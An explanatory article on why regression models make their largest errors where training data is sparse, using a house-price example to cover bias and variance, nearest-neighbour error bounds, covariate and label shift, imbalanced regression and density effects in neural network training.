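# Why regression models make their largest errors where training data is sparse, and what imbalanced benchmarks show

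## Regression models and the two ways data can be sparse

A regression model predicts a number from other information, such as a person's age from a photograph or tomorrow's temperature from today's weather readings. The information is called the input, and the number the model should predict is called the target. An algorithm usually chooses the rule that connects them, using training data, which are past cases with a recorded input and target. The oldest regression models are straight lines fitted to measurements. Newer ones average the most similar past cases, combine hundreds of decision trees, or run the input through a neural network.

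Regression models are seldom equally accurate everywhere. Those flexible enough to fit almost any function usually make their largest errors where training examples were few, for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

Suppose an estate agency has records of 1,000 house sales in one town and wants to predict price from floor area alone. Of these houses, 900 have 50–150 square metres, 90 have 150–250 and only 10 have 250–350. The small houses form a dense region of the data, with an average of nine sales per square metre of their size range, while the large houses form a sparse region, with an average of one sale per ten square metres.

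### Loss and the best possible prediction

Fitting a model requires some measure of how bad a miss is. This measure is the loss, a function of the prediction and the true value that grows as the two move apart. Squared error squares the difference between them; absolute error ignores its sign. The algorithm searches, among all the rules that the model can express, for the rule $f$ with the smallest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training cases:

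$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) calls this average the empirical risk. What matters to a user is the expected risk, the average loss over new cases. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that the empirical risk is usually lower than the expected risk because the rule has already adapted to the cases used to compute it. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a test set kept out of the fitting. The empirical risk gives every case the same weight, so the ten largest houses supply 1 percent of its terms.

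The loss function determines which prediction is best. Suppose five houses of 100 square metres sold for 200, 220, 240, 260 and 580 thousand euros, the last because it overlooks a lake. A model whose only input is floor area must predict the same price for all five. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 300, with a total loss of 100,000 against 118,000 for the median, 240. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, with a total loss of 420 against 560 for the mean.

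The general argument for squared error takes one line of algebra, which the monograph *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) sets out. Write $m(x)$ for the conditional mean, the average target among all cases with input $x$. For any prediction $f(x)$,

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-f(x))^2 \mid x\big]=\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-m(x))^2 \mid x\big]+\big(m(x)-f(x)\big)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is zero exactly when $f(x)=m(x)$. For absolute error, raising the prediction slightly moves it closer to every target above it and farther from every target below it by the same amount. This reduces the average error as long as more targets lie above the prediction than below it, so the error is smallest when half lie on each side, which is the definition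 of the median.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how much the ranking of forecasters can depend on the error measure. He simulated a volatile asset price and scored 100,000 successive forecasts. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and always gave the true conditional mean, while another answered 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The prices were heavily skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones, so the median was less than half the mean. When the informed forecaster switched to the median, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

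With either loss, even an ideal model of price by floor area underpredicts the house by the lake, by 280 thousand euros if it predicts the mean and by 340 thousand if it predicts the median.

### Noise, bias and variance

A real model falls short of the ideal one because it has to estimate the conditional mean from limited data. Imagine drawing many different sets of 1,000 sales from the same town and fitting the same kind of model to each, which gives a slightly different rule $\hat f$ every time. At any input $x$, the expected squared error then splits into three parts:

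$$\mathrm{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2 \mid x\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathrm{E}[\hat f(x)]-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the spread of the targets around their conditional mean. If the five prices above were typical of the town, the noise at 100 square metres would be 20,000, and even a perfect rule would have a root-mean-square error of about 141 thousand euros. Bias is the gap between the conditional mean and the average prediction over the imagined training sets, and variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. Baygin and colleagues caution that this additive decomposition holds only for squared loss.

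More sales records do not reduce the noise, but a better input can. If the data had a column for lake views, a model could predict much of the scatter at 100 square metres. Unlike the noise, bias and variance depend on the model and on the data near $x$. These are the two terms in which a straight line and a flexible model differ.

### Straight lines and flexible models

A straight line for house prices has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a price per extra square metre, and all 1,000 sales help determine them. The line gives a price for a house of 300 square metres even if the town has never sold one. That price barely changes when the agency swaps one small house in its records for another, so the variance is low. But if the true relationship is curved, the line has bias, meaning it is wrong in some places no matter how many sales the agency collects.

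Flexible models, such as nearest-neighbour averages, tree ensembles and neural networks, can fit almost any shape. So can a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points. It can pass through every training point, but changing any one of them can alter the whole curve, so the nearest-neighbour monograph uses it as its example of high variance.

Flexible models rely on nearby data. The simplest example is a model that averages the prices of the ten most similar houses. For a house of 100 square metres, those ten differ from it by about half a square metre at most. For a house of 300 square metres, the ten are every house in the top band, from 250 to 350 square metres, and error grows as close matches become scarcer. Engelke and colleagues point out that flexible models assume almost nothing about the process behind the data, which is a strength where data is plentiful but leads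 to arbitrary behaviour where it is missing. Any guarantee about a region without data has to come from an assumption. The straight line makes a very strong one, and its steady prediction for a 300-square-metre house is only as reliable as that assumption.

In the usual geometric definition, a prediction is interpolation if the new input lies within the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and extrapolation if it lies outside. With floor area as the only input, the hull is the range from the smallest recorded house to the largest. A 400-square-metre house lies outside that range, so a prediction for it is extrapolation.

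Whether a case counts as extrapolation by this definition is only a rough guide to how hard it is to predict. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues, from theory and experiments on real data, that with more than about 100 input dimensions a new case almost never lands inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so by this standard practically every age estimate from a photograph is extrapolation, including the accurate ones. Even in low dimensions the hull can mislead. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a case just outside the hull, close to known examples, may be easier to predict than a case inside it where examples are sparse, although cases outside are harder in most practical settings. In the town, a house of 352 square metres might be close in size to a recorded one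 of 349, while a house of 300 might have no recorded house within twenty square metres of its size.

Engelke and colleagues treat extrapolation as relative to the data at hand, because estimation is difficult wherever data points are few, whether inside or outside their convex hull. For most purposes, "extrapolation" can mean prediction outside the range the data covers, though a sparse region can lie well inside that range.

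### Sparse inputs and rare targets

So far "sparse" has meant few training examples near a given input. Data can also be sparse in the target, meaning that few examples have an outcome near a given value, whatever their inputs. How often each target value occurs is usually called label density. *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression* (2025), a survey, illustrates it with a fuel-consumption dataset whose targets run from 2.7 to 17.3, with few cases near either end. Research on extremes also distinguishes the two kinds of sparsity. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) contrasts the established literature on extreme outcomes with its own subject, inputs of unusual and perhaps unprecedented size.

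In house prices, rare inputs and rare prices mostly occur together, because large houses tend to be expensive. The house by the lake is an exception, since its floor area of 100 square metres is as common as any in the town but its price of 580 thousand euros is rare. A farmhouse of 300 square metres with a ruined roof that sold for 240 thousand would be the opposite case, with an unusual floor area and a common price. More records of large houses would help the model with houses like the farmhouse, but more records of 100-square-metre houses would barely help with the house by the lake, because floor area carries no information about the view.

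Target values can be rare without noise being the cause. In *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the factor of safety of an earth slope, which measures its margin against collapse. A value below 1 means the slope is unstable. The factor comes from an engineering calculation, so it has hardly any random scatter. The researchers chose which slopes to calculate by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the choices evenly over each input parameter, such as the angle of the slope and the friction of the soil, so the inputs were covered about as evenly as possible.

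The factors of safety still came out uneven. Within the range from 0.5 to 6, only 11–12 percent of the slopes had a factor between 0.5 and 1, compared with the 27.9 percent expected from an even spread on a logarithmic scale. The zone from 1 to 2 held 35–37 percent, more than its even share. The factor depends on the parameters in a strongly nonlinear way, and only a small part of the parameter space gives a factor below 1. Teodoru and colleagues note that which zone is rare depends on the parameter ranges. In an earlier study by another group, which used different ranges, the rare zone was 4 to 6. Most practical slopes have factors between 0.9 and 2, so the rare zone need not be the one where engineers make their decisions.

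### When use differs from training

Sparse regions hurt a model's accuracy most when they come up more often in use than in training. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives the two standard descriptions of this mismatch in a form that covers numeric targets as well as categories.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the distribution of the target for any given input stays the same. This would happen if the agency opened a branch in a suburb of large villas where buyers pay the same for a given floor area as they do in the town. The conditional mean is still the right prediction there, but the model now has to estimate it mostly for houses of 250 square metres and up, and its training data had only ten of those.

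Under label shift, also known as target shift or prior probability shift, the mix of targets changes while the distribution of inputs for any given target stays the same. Suppose the agency tests its model on a sample with equally many houses from every price band, and the houses within each band are as they were before. Expensive houses are now far more common at every floor area, which raises the conditional mean. For example, if 95 percent of the 100-square-metre houses originally sell for 250 thousand euros and 5 percent for 600 thousand, their mean price is 267.5 thousand. If the new sample makes the expensive ones ten times as common relative to the others, the mean at that floor area rises to about 371 thousand. A model that predicted the original mean exactly would then be too low by more than 100 thousand on average for these houses.

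In general, the new distribution of the target at a given input is proportional to the old one times a weight that depends only on the target. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, uses this rule to create label shift in regression tasks by dividing the numeric target into ten bins and giving each bin its own weight.

Imbalanced regression is the task of learning from very uneven label density when accuracy matters over the whole target range. It is usually formalized as label shift. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022) describes the task as training on skewed targets and testing on uniform ones, so the model has to estimate a different conditional distribution from the one that generated its training data. Real changes can combine label shift and covariate shift. Tasche shows that whenever the reweighting from the training to the test distribution splits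 into one factor for the input and one for the target, the change is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

### Why the average error conceals this

Suppose the agency's model has a mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of its errors) of 20 thousand euros on the 900 small houses, 40 thousand on the 90 medium ones and 150 thousand on the 10 large ones. Over all 1,000 sales, the MAE is 23.1 thousand. If the error on the large houses doubled to 300 thousand, the overall MAE would rise only to 24.6 thousand. *On Regression in Extreme Regions* (2023) notes that errors at extreme inputs generally have a negligible effect on a model's global error because those inputs are so rare. Errors on rare targets also have little effect on the average, so a model that only ever predicts common values can still score well on an ordinary test set.

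## How error grows as the number of nearby examples falls

The variance of a nearest-neighbour average depends on how many neighbours it includes, and its bias depends on how far away they are.

### The error of a nearest-neighbour average

*Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov and Hang, 2024) bounds this error at a single input $x$. The steps below follow the paper's but omit a logarithmic factor that it needs for a guarantee covering all inputs at once.

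Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $d$ the number of inputs. The density $p(x)$ measures how thickly the training inputs lie around $x$: a small region of volume $v$ holds about $n\,p(x)\,v$ examples. The conditional mean $m$ must not jump about, so assume

$$|m(x)-m(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|^{\beta}$$

for some constant $L$ and a smoothness $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, $L$ is simply the steepest slope that the function can have.

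Now average the targets of the $k$ nearest examples. If each target has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/k$, whatever the density. The density enters through the distance. A ball of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^d$ and so holds roughly $n\,p(x)\,r^d$ examples, which means that $k$ neighbours reach out to a radius of about

$$r_k(x)\approx\left(\frac{k}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{1/d}$$

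At that distance the conditional mean can differ from $m(x)$ by at most $L\,r_k^{\beta}$, and this limits the bias. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{squared error at }x\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+L^2\left(\frac{k}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{2\beta/d}$$

where $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. More neighbours shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The best compromise makes them about equal, at a $k$ proportional to $(n\,p(x))^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, and the squared error is then proportional to

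$$L^{2d/(2\beta+d)}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

The error at $x$ depends on the total number of examples $n$ and the local density $p(x)$ only through their product $n\,p(x)$. A model trained on a million examples is no more accurate at $x$ than one trained on a thousand if $p(x)$ is a thousand times lower in the larger dataset.

### The town's houses

In the estate agency's records, the density of examples $n\,p(x)$ is 9 houses per square metre of floor area at 100 square metres and 0.1 at 300. With one input and $\beta=1$, the exponent is 2/3, so the squared error is $90^{2/3}\approx 20$ times as large at 300 square metres as at 100, and the typical error is about 4.5 times as large.

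Suppose the noise variance is 20,000 everywhere (in squared thousands of euros, as in the earlier example) and the price never changes by more than 2 thousand euros per square metre. At 100 square metres, the best choice is then about 93 neighbours. They lie within 5 square metres, and the root-mean-square error of their average, measured against the conditional mean, is at most about 18 thousand euros. At 300 square metres, the best choice is 5 neighbours, which lie up to 25 square metres away, and the error can reach about 81 thousand euros. Variance makes up about 4,000 of the 6,500 units of squared error there, so another set of 1,000 sales would give a noticeably different prediction.

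The comparison understates the error in the sparse region because it lets the model choose a different $k$ for each house, whereas standard nearest-neighbour software applies one $k$ everywhere. If the agency uses 93 because that suits most of its houses, the 93 nearest neighbours of a 300-square-metre house include 83 houses smaller than 250 square metres. The average size of all 93 is about 214 square metres, so if prices rise by 2 thousand euros per square metre, the prediction is about 170 thousand euros too low.

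The factor of 4.5 also overstates the difference a user would notice, because it compares errors measured from the conditional mean, while actual sale prices include noise. Against actual prices, the root-mean-square error would be about 143 thousand euros at 100 square metres and 163 thousand at 300, a difference of only 14 percent. Very noisy targets can hide a large loss of accuracy in the sparse region.

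### More inputs

With ten inputs instead of one, the exponent $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ falls from 2/3 to 1/6. Having ninety times fewer examples then raises the squared error by a factor of only about 2.1 and the typical error by a factor of about 1.5. The gap between the sparse and dense regions narrows mainly because the dense region also lacks close neighbours. If 900 examples are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that holds ten of them needs sides 64 percent as long as the whole cube's. If there are only ten examples, it needs to be as large as the whole cube.

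Taken literally, this would make learning from photographs hopeless, since $d$ runs into the thousands. Learning still works, according to the usual explanation, because real inputs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proves for a related problem that the rates depend only on this intrinsic dimension, even though the method doesn't need it as an input.

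A large dataset can help surprisingly little when its examples are spread over more dimensions than the cases of interest. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) considers a model with many broad training examples that fill $D$ dimensions and a few examples from the cases of interest, which lie on or very near a $d$-dimensional surface. One person's handwriting within a large collection of images would be such a case. The paper shows that $n_P$ broad examples reduce error about as much as $n_P^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+D)}$ examples from the cases of interest. For $\beta=1$, $D=10$ and $d=2$, the exponent is 1/3, so a million broad examples help about as much as a hundred from the cases of interest.

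### A straight line uses all the data

The variance of a straight line follows a different law. Penn State's online statistics notes give the standard formula for the uncertainty of a fitted line at an input $x$, which in terms of the noise variance reads

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average training input. Statisticians call the expression in brackets the leverage of $x$. It depends only on the total number of training examples, how widely they spread and how far $x$ is from their average, and has no term for the number of examples near $x$.

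The notes illustrate this with skin cancer mortality in 49 American states, predicted from latitude. At 40 degrees, close to the average of 39.5, the standard error of the line is 2.75 deaths per 10 million people. At 28 degrees, on the edge of the data, it is 7.42.

If the town's houses lie evenly within each size band, the average floor area is 111 square metres, and the standard error of the line is 4.6 thousand euros at 100 square metres and 19.4 thousand at 300. The line is also less precise for large houses, but only because they are far from the average size. If the agency had many small houses, many large ones and none in between, the standard error would be smallest in the middle of the gap.

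The line has low variance but can be biased. Suppose that price rises by 2 thousand euros per square metre up to 200 square metres and by only 1 thousand after that. The best-fitting line is then about 66 thousand too high at 300, because the 945 houses below 200 square metres largely determine its slope. With 1,000 sales, its total error at 300 is about 69 thousand, still slightly better than the 81 thousand guaranteed for the neighbour average. With ten times as many sales, the neighbour average improves to about 37 thousand, while the line stays at 67. A biased line can therefore be the better choice in a sparse region when data is limited.

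### Flexible models that adapt to the density

The neighbour average can reach its best error in both regions only if $k$ is chosen separately for each. Kernel smoothing, a related method that averages all examples within a fixed distance of $x$, has the same problem. A window of 5 square metres on either side is about right at 100 square metres, but at 300 it contains only one house on average. A window of 25 is about right at 300, but at 100 it includes 450 houses and can bias the estimate by up to 50 thousand euros.

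Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, proved that ordinary least squares can avoid this choice. They studied one input between 0 and 1 and fitted, by least squares, the best function of any shape whose slope never exceeds 1. With high probability the error at every $x$ at once stays within a constant multiple of $t_n(x)$, the solution of

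$$t_n(x)^2\cdot P\big([x-t_n(x),\,x+t_n(x)]\big)=\frac{\log n}{n}$$

where $P$ gives the share of training inputs in an interval. If the density varies smoothly and is not too small, this comes to about $(\log n/(n\,p(x)))^{1/3}$. They also proved that no method can improve on $t_n(x)$ by more than a constant factor. The cube root gives the same factor of 4.5 for ninety times fewer examples as the neighbour calculation. They describe $n\,p(x)$ as the "local effective sample size".

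The result holds even though least squares minimizes total squared error, which the small houses dominate. If the fitted curve were too far from the truth at some point, changing it only near that point would lower the total, so it could not have been the least-squares fit. A function that can bend in one place without moving elsewhere therefore avoids the trade-off between large and small houses that a straight line has to make. The proof applies to the exact minimum, but in practice neural networks stop short of it, often before they have learned the sparse regions.

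The guarantee assumes that the allowed slope is set correctly in advance, and that doubling the width of a small interval never multiplies its share of the data by more than a fixed factor. Even with the guarantee, error can still be larger where data is sparse. In one example, the density over the middle half of the range shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ as the dataset grows. The error there falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ under a constant density.

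### When use concentrates on the sparse region

The error at each input can be used to predict the average error under covariate shift. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training inputs, with density $p$, let $Q$ be the distribution of the inputs in use, and let $r=2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ be the exponent derived above. The squared error at input $x$ is about $(n\,p(x))^{-r}$, so the average squared error in use is about $n^{-r}$ times the average of $p(X)^{-r}$ for $X$ drawn from $Q$.

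Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, builds a general theory on averages of this kind. The central object is the transfer function

$$\mathcal T(\gamma)=\mathrm{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[p(X)^{-\gamma}\big]$$

It is large when the inputs in use often fall where training data was thin. At $\gamma=0$ it equals 1, and it may become infinite once $\gamma$ is large enough. The largest value up to which it stays finite is the integrability index, $\gamma^*$. For a model with training data from $P$ only, a suitable estimator has, with high probability, an average squared error in use of at most

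$$C\;\mathcal T\big(\min(\gamma,r)\big)\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\min(\gamma,r)}$$

for any $\gamma$ below $\gamma^*$, with a constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$.

If $\gamma^*$ is larger than $r$, the change of inputs does not slow learning and multiplies the guaranteed error by only a constant factor. That factor can still be large. The town's floor areas have a limited range and a positive density throughout, so $\gamma^*$ is infinite, but $\mathcal T(2/3)$ is about 35 for the town's own mix of houses, 198 for a mix with equally many from each size band and 464 for a suburb of large villas only. Compared with the town's own mix, the guaranteed squared error is between 5 and 6 times as large for the even mix and 13 times as large for the villas.

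If $\gamma^*$ lies between zero and $r$, the error falls more slowly, roughly as $n^{-\gamma^*}$, because too many of the inputs the model is used on lie where $n\,p(x)$ is below 1. The model typically has no training example near such inputs, and their share is at most $n^{-\gamma}\,\mathcal T(\gamma)$. A smoother function would not make the error fall faster, because $\beta$ no longer appears in the exponent. Suppose the density of floor areas falls off exponentially, and half as fast in the new market as in the old one. Then $\gamma^*=1/2$, and a hundred times more data reduces the squared error by a factor of 10. Without the shift, the factor would be about 22.

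If the training density is zero on part of the range in use, $\mathcal T$ is infinite for every positive $\gamma$ and the bound places no limit on the error. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov point out that in this case no estimator converges to the true function on the missing part, however large the dataset.

The sparse region of a very long-tailed distribution can slow learning even when training and test data follow the same distribution. For Pareto distributions, whose density falls off as $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$, Zamolodchikov finds an index of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ in this matched case. With $\alpha=1$ the index is 1/2, below the 2/3 that applies to a single input variable and $\beta=1$.

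The theory also includes a lower bound, which shows that no estimator can guarantee a better exponent for all pairs of distributions with the same indices. Its proof uses Pareto distributions as the hard cases. The upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds assume that the training and in-use densities stay roughly constant within a unit distance of any point. Exponential and Pareto distributions satisfy this condition, but Gaussian distributions do not, and neither do densities that fall to zero at a point as a power of the distance to it.

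The estimator that achieves the upper bound is a neighbour average with a different $k$ at every input. It first estimates the local density from the distance between $x$ and its $\ell$-th nearest training example, with $\ell$ around $\log n$. For 1,000 sales, $\ell$ is about 7. The seventh-nearest house differs in size by 0.4 square metres from a house of 100 square metres and by 35 from a house of 300, which reproduces the 90-fold difference in density. This estimate is crude, but it only has to be right within a constant factor. The estimator then calculates $k$ from the formula for the best compromise, with a minimum of about $\log n$.

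Zamolodtchikov and Hang had compared this rule with a fixed $k$. For exponentially distributed inputs in one dimension with $\beta=1$, their upper bound on the squared error falls at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ with the best fixed $k$ and as $n^{-2/3}$ with the local $k$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even without any shift. Upper bounds do not prove that a fixed $k$ does worse on every problem, but the gap between them has the same cause as in the town example.

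### A few examples from the new distribution

A model's owner can often collect some new data from the region where the model will be used. Under an earlier theory, error could then fall only as fast as it would with the better of the two datasets, old or new, alone. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, showed that error sometimes falls much faster when the two are combined, and Zamolodtchikov's theory gives the conditions for this.

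In an example with one exponentially distributed input and $\beta=1$, the input's density falls off three times as slowly in use as in training. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million old examples from the training distribution give a squared error of about 0.01, as do a thousand new ones from the distribution in use. Together they give about 0.003, because a combined estimator can rely on whichever sample is denser at each point. The old sample is very dense at common inputs but almost absent from the tail, where the new sample is denser. The gain disappears when one sample is so large that it is the better source almost everywhere.

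Predicting each case well is harder than predicting their average. If the agency wants the average price of the houses in a new suburb, it can match each house to its single nearest neighbour in the old records and average the results. Viel shows that the variance of such an average shrinks in proportion to the sample sizes for any fixed number of neighbours, so a single neighbour is a good choice because it has the least bias. If the function has one or two inputs and a limited slope, the squared error of the average falls as fast as that of an ordinary sample mean. This can hold even when the inputs at prediction time have a heavier tail than the training inputs, as long as it is less than about twice as heavy. Individual errors in the sparse region largely cancel in the average, but they do not cancel when predicting the price of one particular villa.

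### Noise and complexity

The factor of 20 for the town assumed equal noise and equal smoothness in both regions. For one input and $\beta=1$, the squared error of the best neighbour average is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L\,\sigma^2}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{2/3}$$

so slope, noise variance and local count trade off one for one. Ninety times fewer houses do as much harm as a price curve ninety times as steep, or as a noise variance ninety times as large. If large houses sold at very predictable prices, with a scatter of 15 thousand euros against 141 thousand for small ones, the model would estimate the conditional mean equally well in both regions.

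Without noise, which is nearly the case in the slope-stability data, averaging over neighbours has no purpose. The single nearest neighbour is then the best choice, and the error grows in proportion to the distance to it. With one input variable, having ninety times fewer examples would raise the error by a factor of up to 90, compared with 4.5 in the noisy case. Low noise makes accurate prediction possible in sparse regions, but sparsity raises the error by a larger factor.

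Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Error Distribution Smoothing*, turn the trade-off between complexity and count into a measure of imbalance. For a region $\Omega$ of the input space that contains $N$ training examples, they define the complexity-to-density ratio as

$$\rho(\Omega)=\frac{g_c(\Omega)\,g_s(\Omega)}{N}$$

where $g_s$ is the squared distance between the two points of the region farthest apart and $g_c$ is the largest value in the region of the norm of the function's second derivatives, a measure of how sharply it curves. Curvature takes the place of slope because their reference model interpolates linearly between examples. It divides the input space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with an example at each corner, and it is exact wherever the function is straight. Its error inside a triangle is at most $\tfrac12 g_c g_s$. Every triangle has the same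 number of corners, so this bound is proportional to $\rho$. The derivation assumes noise-free targets, and measuring $g_c$ directly would require knowing the function, so in practice they use the interpolation error itself as a stand-in.

In the motivating example, the training inputs are uniform over a square from −3 to 3 on both axes, so no region is sparse. The function $1/(0.33+x_1^2+x_2^2)$ has a sharp peak at the origin and flattens quickly away from it. The norm of its second derivatives is about 26 at the peak and 0.07 three units away. In two dimensions, the squared size of a triangle is inversely proportional to the density of examples, so the peak would need about 370 times as many examples per unit of area to have the same error bound. Uniform sampling therefore leaves the largest errors around the peak.

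Chen and colleagues then thinned the training data where the function was simple and kept it where the function was complex. In a simulation of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of air convection, an equation-fitting method had a maximum error of 0.715 with the full dataset and 0.189 with the much smaller selected one. On measurements from a cart balancing a pole and from a quadcopter, neural networks trained on the selected data also had lower maximum errors, but slightly higher root-mean-square errors. The published version, *Error distribution smoothing for low-dimensional imbalanced regression* (2026), reports that maximum error fell by up to about a factor of ten. All of these problems have only a few inputs, and the triangulation becomes impractical with many.

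## How neural network training favours dense regions

Neural network training stops before it reaches the exact minimum, where least squares adapts to the local density. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps, and for much of the process the dense regions largely determine the direction of those steps.

### What each region contributes to a training step

The basic training method is gradient descent. At each step it calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter changed slightly (the gradient), and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and squared error, the gradient is

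$$\nabla\hat R(\theta)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)$$

so each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to its error and to the sensitivity of its prediction. If all errors and sensitivities are equal, the ten houses above 250 square metres supply 1 percent of the gradient. If their errors are ten times as large as those of the other houses, their share rises to about 9 percent. Under absolute error it would stay at 1 percent, because only the sign of each error then enters the gradient.

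Suppose one parameter adds the same amount to every predicted price. Without it, predictions for the 990 smaller houses are right on average, while those for the ten large houses are 200 thousand euros too low. Training sets this parameter to 2 thousand euros, where 990 predictions that are on average 2 thousand too high balance ten that are 198 thousand too low. To raise its predictions for the large houses further, the network has to use parameters that affect these houses more than the smaller ones, and it has ten examples to learn this from.

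Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analysed any smooth loss that splits into a large majority part and a small minority part. They proved that under strong imbalance, a small step down the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, except at some points close to where the majority's gradient is zero. Training therefore tends to move first towards a solution that fits the majority alone. The solution to the full problem is nearby, but the gradient in that region is small, so progress is slow. In an image-classification test with a 3 percent minority, the two solutions differed by 0.6 percent of the length of the parameter vector, yet gradient descent needed 469 epochs (passes through the training data) to get from one to the other.

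The same researchers also kept only 50 of the 5,000 images of one class in a ten-class dataset. ResNet-18, a common image network, recognized almost none of the 50 for about 60 epochs. It took nearly four times as many epochs to reach 90 percent training accuracy on that class as on the whole dataset. A network with about four times as many parameters took about 2.5 times as many epochs on that class as on the whole dataset.

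Those experiments were all classification, but *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, included regression. It calculated how long training can go on before any minority with a given weight $\psi$ in the loss could gain while the majority loses. The upper bound on this time grows as $1/\psi^2$ for gradient descent but only as $1/\psi$ for sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and so moves every parameter at the same speed. Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam, the family of methods that trains most modern networks. Under sign descent, a weak but consistent signal from a sparse region can move a parameter at full speed once the dense region no longer contributes to its gradient.

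Upper bounds alone cannot show that one method is faster, so Lezane and colleagues measured the delay in linear regressions on superconductor data and song release years. When the minority's weight fell by a factor of 10, gradient descent's delay relative to sign descent's grew by a factor of about 8 on the superconductor data and 2.3 on the song data. The bounds suggest a factor of 10, which is much closer to the superconductor result.

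### Learning speed and density

The share of the gradient says little about which patterns a network learns first. With evenly spread inputs, networks learn slow variation before fast variation, a tendency known as frequency bias. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out what happens when the inputs are uneven. In their theoretical model, a pattern of frequency $\kappa$ takes a time of order

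$$\frac{\kappa^d}{p(x)}$$

to learn around an input $x$, where $p(x)$ is the local density and $d$ the number of input coordinates. The inputs all have length 1, so they lie on a circle if $d=2$ and on a sphere if $d=3$.

The model relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how much a small training step on an example at $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. In extremely wide networks this kernel hardly changes during training, so a linear equation describes how the remaining error $r$ shrinks:

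$$\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial t}=-\int k(x,x')\,p(x')\,r(x')\,dx'$$

The density appears inside the integral because every training example contributes a correction. Some error patterns keep their shape and simply shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$. These are the eigenfunctions of the equation, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the speed. For a two-layer network on the circle, with a density that is constant within each of several arcs, Basri and colleagues proved that an eigenfunction $f$ satisfies

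$$f''(x)=-\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x)$$

A sine wave of frequency $\kappa$ satisfies $f''=-\kappa^2 f$. Within an arc of density $p$, the eigenfunction is therefore a sine wave with $\kappa^2=p/(\pi\lambda)$, so the learning speed is $\lambda=p/(\pi\kappa^2)$. An arc with a tenth of the density needs ten times as many steps to learn the same wave. They prove that the number of steps needed to learn a wave everywhere on the circle grows at most as $\kappa^2/p^*$, up to logarithmic factors, where $p^*$ is the lowest density on the circle.

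They also trained a two-layer network on three arcs with densities in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4. The two sparser arcs took 1.96 and 3.89 times as long to learn as the densest one, close to the predicted 2 and 4. For inputs with more than two coordinates, the formula is a conjecture. On a sphere whose two halves differed in density by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the learning times differed by factors of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. The researchers attribute the shortfall to how sensitive these experiments are to sampling.

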